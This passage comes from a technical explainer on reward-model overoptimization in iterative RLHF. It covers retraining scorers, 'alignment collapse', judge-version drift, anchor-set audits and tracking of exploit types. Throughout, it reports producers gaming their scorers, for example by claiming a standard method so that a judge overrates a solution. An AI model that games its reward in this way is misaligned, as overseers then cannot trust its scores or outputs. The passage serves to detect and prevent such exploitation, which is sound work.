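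In the formula, the number of rounds affects only the β part, so retraining does not change the regressional shortfall, which belongs to α. Retraining may also leave some causal failures in place, if they behave like noise. But this conclusion assumes that α and β stay the same in every round. If each round adds labels and the scorer becomes less noisy, α could rise.

The other assumption is that distances add up from round to round, which describes a producer that starts each round where it ended the last. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested this setup and several others over four rounds. They used a producer with 410 million parameters and a much larger reward model in place of human judgment. In each round they collected new preferences on 1,000 instructions, retrained the scorer and optimized the producer again.

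After one round, the true score fell below zero once the KL distance passed about 200. When the producer restarted from its base model each round, the true score stayed positive in later rounds, even at that distance. Training each scorer on preferences from all rounds so far worked best. Improvement levelled off after three rounds, and a little overoptimization remained after four.

Continuing from the previous producer best fits the formula, but it worked worst in practice. That producer overoptimized again in the second round and did not recover, with an average true score at or below zero in the third and fourth. Even if a better scorer stops rewarding an exploit, a producer that has already learned it may not return to good behaviour.

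### The case against simple retraining

*Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) argues that simple retraining can make the problem worse, because the producer's outputs become the scorer's training data. The paper models the process as a Stackelberg game, in which the producer moves first, as leader, by choosing its parameters θ, and the scorer responds, as follower, by fitting its parameters φ to the resulting outputs.

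Let J be the producer's average score, less a KL penalty. A producer that planned for the scorer's response would follow the gradient

∂J/∂θ + (∂J/∂φ)(dφ/dθ).

Ordinary training uses only the first term, which treats the scorer as fixed. The second, the steering term, combines the effect of the producer's outputs on the scorer's future parameters with the effect of those parameters on the producer's score.

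Gauthier and colleagues show that including this term is equivalent to adding a bonus or penalty to each output's score. Giving an output slightly more weight in the training data would shift the scorer's parameters. The output gets a bonus if that shift would raise the producer's average score, and a penalty if it would lower it.

Ignoring the steering term in training can lead to what they call alignment collapse. The producer moves towards outputs that the scorer overrates, and the scorer then retrains on a sample full of them. The scorer may correct that error, but by then the producer has moved to another region with little training data. A scorer too simple to represent the goal may never fit all these regions at once, in which case the cycle continues.

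Their correction, foresighted policy optimization, puts the steering term back. The exact calculation is impractical for a large scorer, so they simplify it to

corrected score = U − γ(U − V)s,

where s measures how sensitive the score is to the scorer's parameters and γ sets the strength of the correction. Suppose γs is 0.5 for two solutions at the mathematics interface. One scores 90 but deserves 70, so its corrected score is 80. The other scores 84 and deserves 86, so its corrected score is 85 and it wins.

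This version requires V, which a team rarely has for every output. Gauthier and colleagues therefore offer a lookahead version that compares the scorer before and after its last update. If the update cut a solution's score from 94 to 90, the old scorer had probably overrated it, and the correction lowers the score further.

Both versions assume that the retraining labels are sound. The exact steering term also risks giving an output a bonus for making the scorer overrate the producer's other outputs. The simplified version avoids this by counting only an output's effect on its own score.

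### How strong the evidence for collapse is

Gauthier and colleagues first used a simulated problem with a known goal and a small neural network as the scorer. Over 4,000 rounds, ordinary retraining approached the best output and then drifted away, while the corrected version reached it. Enlarging the scorer's two layers from 32 to 256 units each largely removed this drift. Keeping all past training data did too, but keeping the latest 500 samples instead of only the latest one did not reliably help.

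They then trained Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model, for 500 rounds. In each round the model wrote eight answers, the scorer chose one, and both trained on the result. A frozen copy of Llama supplied the preferences. Another language model, Qwen3.5-9B, compared the trained models' answers on TruthfulQA, a test of 817 questions about common misconceptions.

| Comparison with ordinary retraining | Wins | Losses | Ties | Win rate without ties |
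|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correction using the true preferences | 440 | 256 | 121 | 63.22% |
| Lookahead correction | 242 | 201 | 374 | 54.63% |

The larger win rate is little guide to what a team could achieve in practice, because that version consulted the source of the true preferences while choosing among answers. The lookahead result is more relevant but fairly weak. Its one-sided p-value is 0.029, so a two-sided test would give about 0.057, and each method had only one training run. Only the scorer's final layer was trained, which probably made collapse more likely than with a fully trainable scorer.

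The theory assumes that the scorer's training problem has a single best solution with a bowl-shaped loss around it. Gauthier and colleagues checked the curvature condition at 81 points in their simulation, and it failed at every one. Their simplified correction still pointed in nearly the same direction as the fuller calculation.

Simple retraining is therefore hardest to justify when the scorer is small and learns mainly from recent outputs. Wolf and colleagues' results also support keeping the old data. A team should probably keep that data and restart the producer from a sound version before trying a more complicated correction.

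It also helps to keep the producer and scorer separate. *Co-Evolving Policy and Reward for Code Generation* (2026) trained both roles in one small set of added parameters. The pass rate on training problems rose, but performance on a separate coding benchmark fell. In the comparison run with only one role, benchmark performance stayed near its starting level. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) warns that a producer and scorer that adapt to each other without outside evidence can settle on shared shortcuts.

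### When to audit again

A team should run a new audit after any of these events.

| Event | What may have changed | First check |
|---|---|---|
| A new lesson writer or other downstream component | The value of the same solutions | Mark new pages made from old solutions |
| A new generator or generator prompt, or another round of training | The solutions the judge sees | Audit fresh accepted solutions |
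| A new judge version or judge prompt | The scores | Rescore solutions with known marks |
| A new kind of word problem | The solutions and their value | Audit a sample of the new problems |
| An unexplained change in the average score | Any of the above | Rescore the known solutions, then audit fresh ones |

A company that supplies a judge may update it without notice, so event triggers are not enough. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) uses an anchor set, a fixed collection of outputs with human labels, to tell whether the judge or the producer has changed. The current judge rescores the anchors at regular intervals. The producer cannot alter the anchors or their labels, so a lasting shift in the anchors' scores points to a change in the judge.

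In Li's experiments, the method detected a silent version change in all 60 runs and never attributed it to the producer. A common alternative, repeating a standard significance test after each new observation, raised a false alarm on 75% of streams in which nothing had changed. Li's test limits the total chance of a false alarm however often the team checks the results. But anchors can't show that a producer has found new outputs that an unchanged judge overrates, so the team still has to audit fresh outputs.

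Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, propose running about 200 scorings of anchors before putting a new judge into use. If every score has moved by a similar amount, the team can recalibrate. If the anchors now rank in a different order, the team has to rescore its outputs, because no adjustment to the old scores can recover the new order. If the new judge gives nearly everything the same score, the team should not use it.

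That last case arose when Mistral-Small 3.2 replaced version 3.1 as the scorer of research proposals. The new version gave 93% of proposals the same score, and 59% of the top-ranked group changed. It still wrote specific comments on each proposal, so reading the comments would not have exposed the fault. On code reviews, the same version's scores still separated good work from bad, so the anchors should come from the team's own task.

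Scheduled audits catch problems that the triggers miss. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026) describes a production system that sends about 300 outputs to human raters each week. The sample covers every kind of decision the judge makes and favours newer catalogue items, where drift is most likely.

### Retraining without losing the evidence

When an audit shows that the score no longer tracks the goal, the team can retrain the scorer as follows.

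1. Save the current producer, scorer, downstream components and audit results.
2. Collect fresh outputs from the current producer and have an independent auditor label them.
3. Add these to all the earlier labelled data, and set some aside for testing.
4. Train the new scorer and compare it with the old one on the anchors and on the fresh test outputs.
5. Restart the producer from a version that predates the exploit, and train it against the new scorer.
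6. Audit the finished results again before release, and keep the old versions in case the new ones fail.

The producer has to supply the outputs in step 2, since the system uses those outputs. It must never supply the labels, the anchor set, the reference answers or the choice of which outputs to audit. The same rule applies to a copy of the producer in another role, because its errors are unlikely to be independent of the producer's. The test labels should also stay out of the scorer's training. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) followed this principle by checking a scorer on 25,600 of the producer's answers per run, using an answer key that the scorer had never been given. The gap between reward and truth stayed flat throughout training.

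### Detecting a new dominant failure

Retraining can remove one failure and leave another as the main problem. *No More Stale Feedback* (2026) found that the most common causes of an agent's failures shifted between early, middle and late training in all four environments it examined. Such a shift can occur without changing the total gap between score and goal, so the team should repeat the separate measurements from its original diagnosis.

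Suppose the designers of the mathematics system retrain the judge because it overrates solutions that claim to use a standard method. They audit 100 unselected solutions and 100 winners before and after the retraining.

| Measurement | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Overrating of unselected solutions | 14 | 3 |
| Rise in score from adding the claim | 9 | 0 |
| Further overrating from best-of-sixteen | 8 | 13 |
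| Further overrating that noise predicts | 7.5 | 5 |
| Total overrating of winners | 22 | 16 |

The total has fallen by six points, and the causal failure that prompted the retraining is gone. But selection now adds eight points more than noise can explain, up from half a point before the retraining. The judge probably has a new weakness among high-scoring solutions. The designers should run another pressure sweep and use a lower n until they know where the marks begin to fall.

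During training, the team can track each known type of exploit separately. Lyu and colleagues tested their producer every ten steps and recorded the share of answers that were wrong but accepted for each type. They subtracted each type's starting share so that the judge's original errors would not count as exploitation. If one type's share fell while another's rose, that would show that the producer had switched exploits. The team also needs an "other" category for accepted errors that fit no known type. If that category grows, someone should read those outputs before the next retraining.
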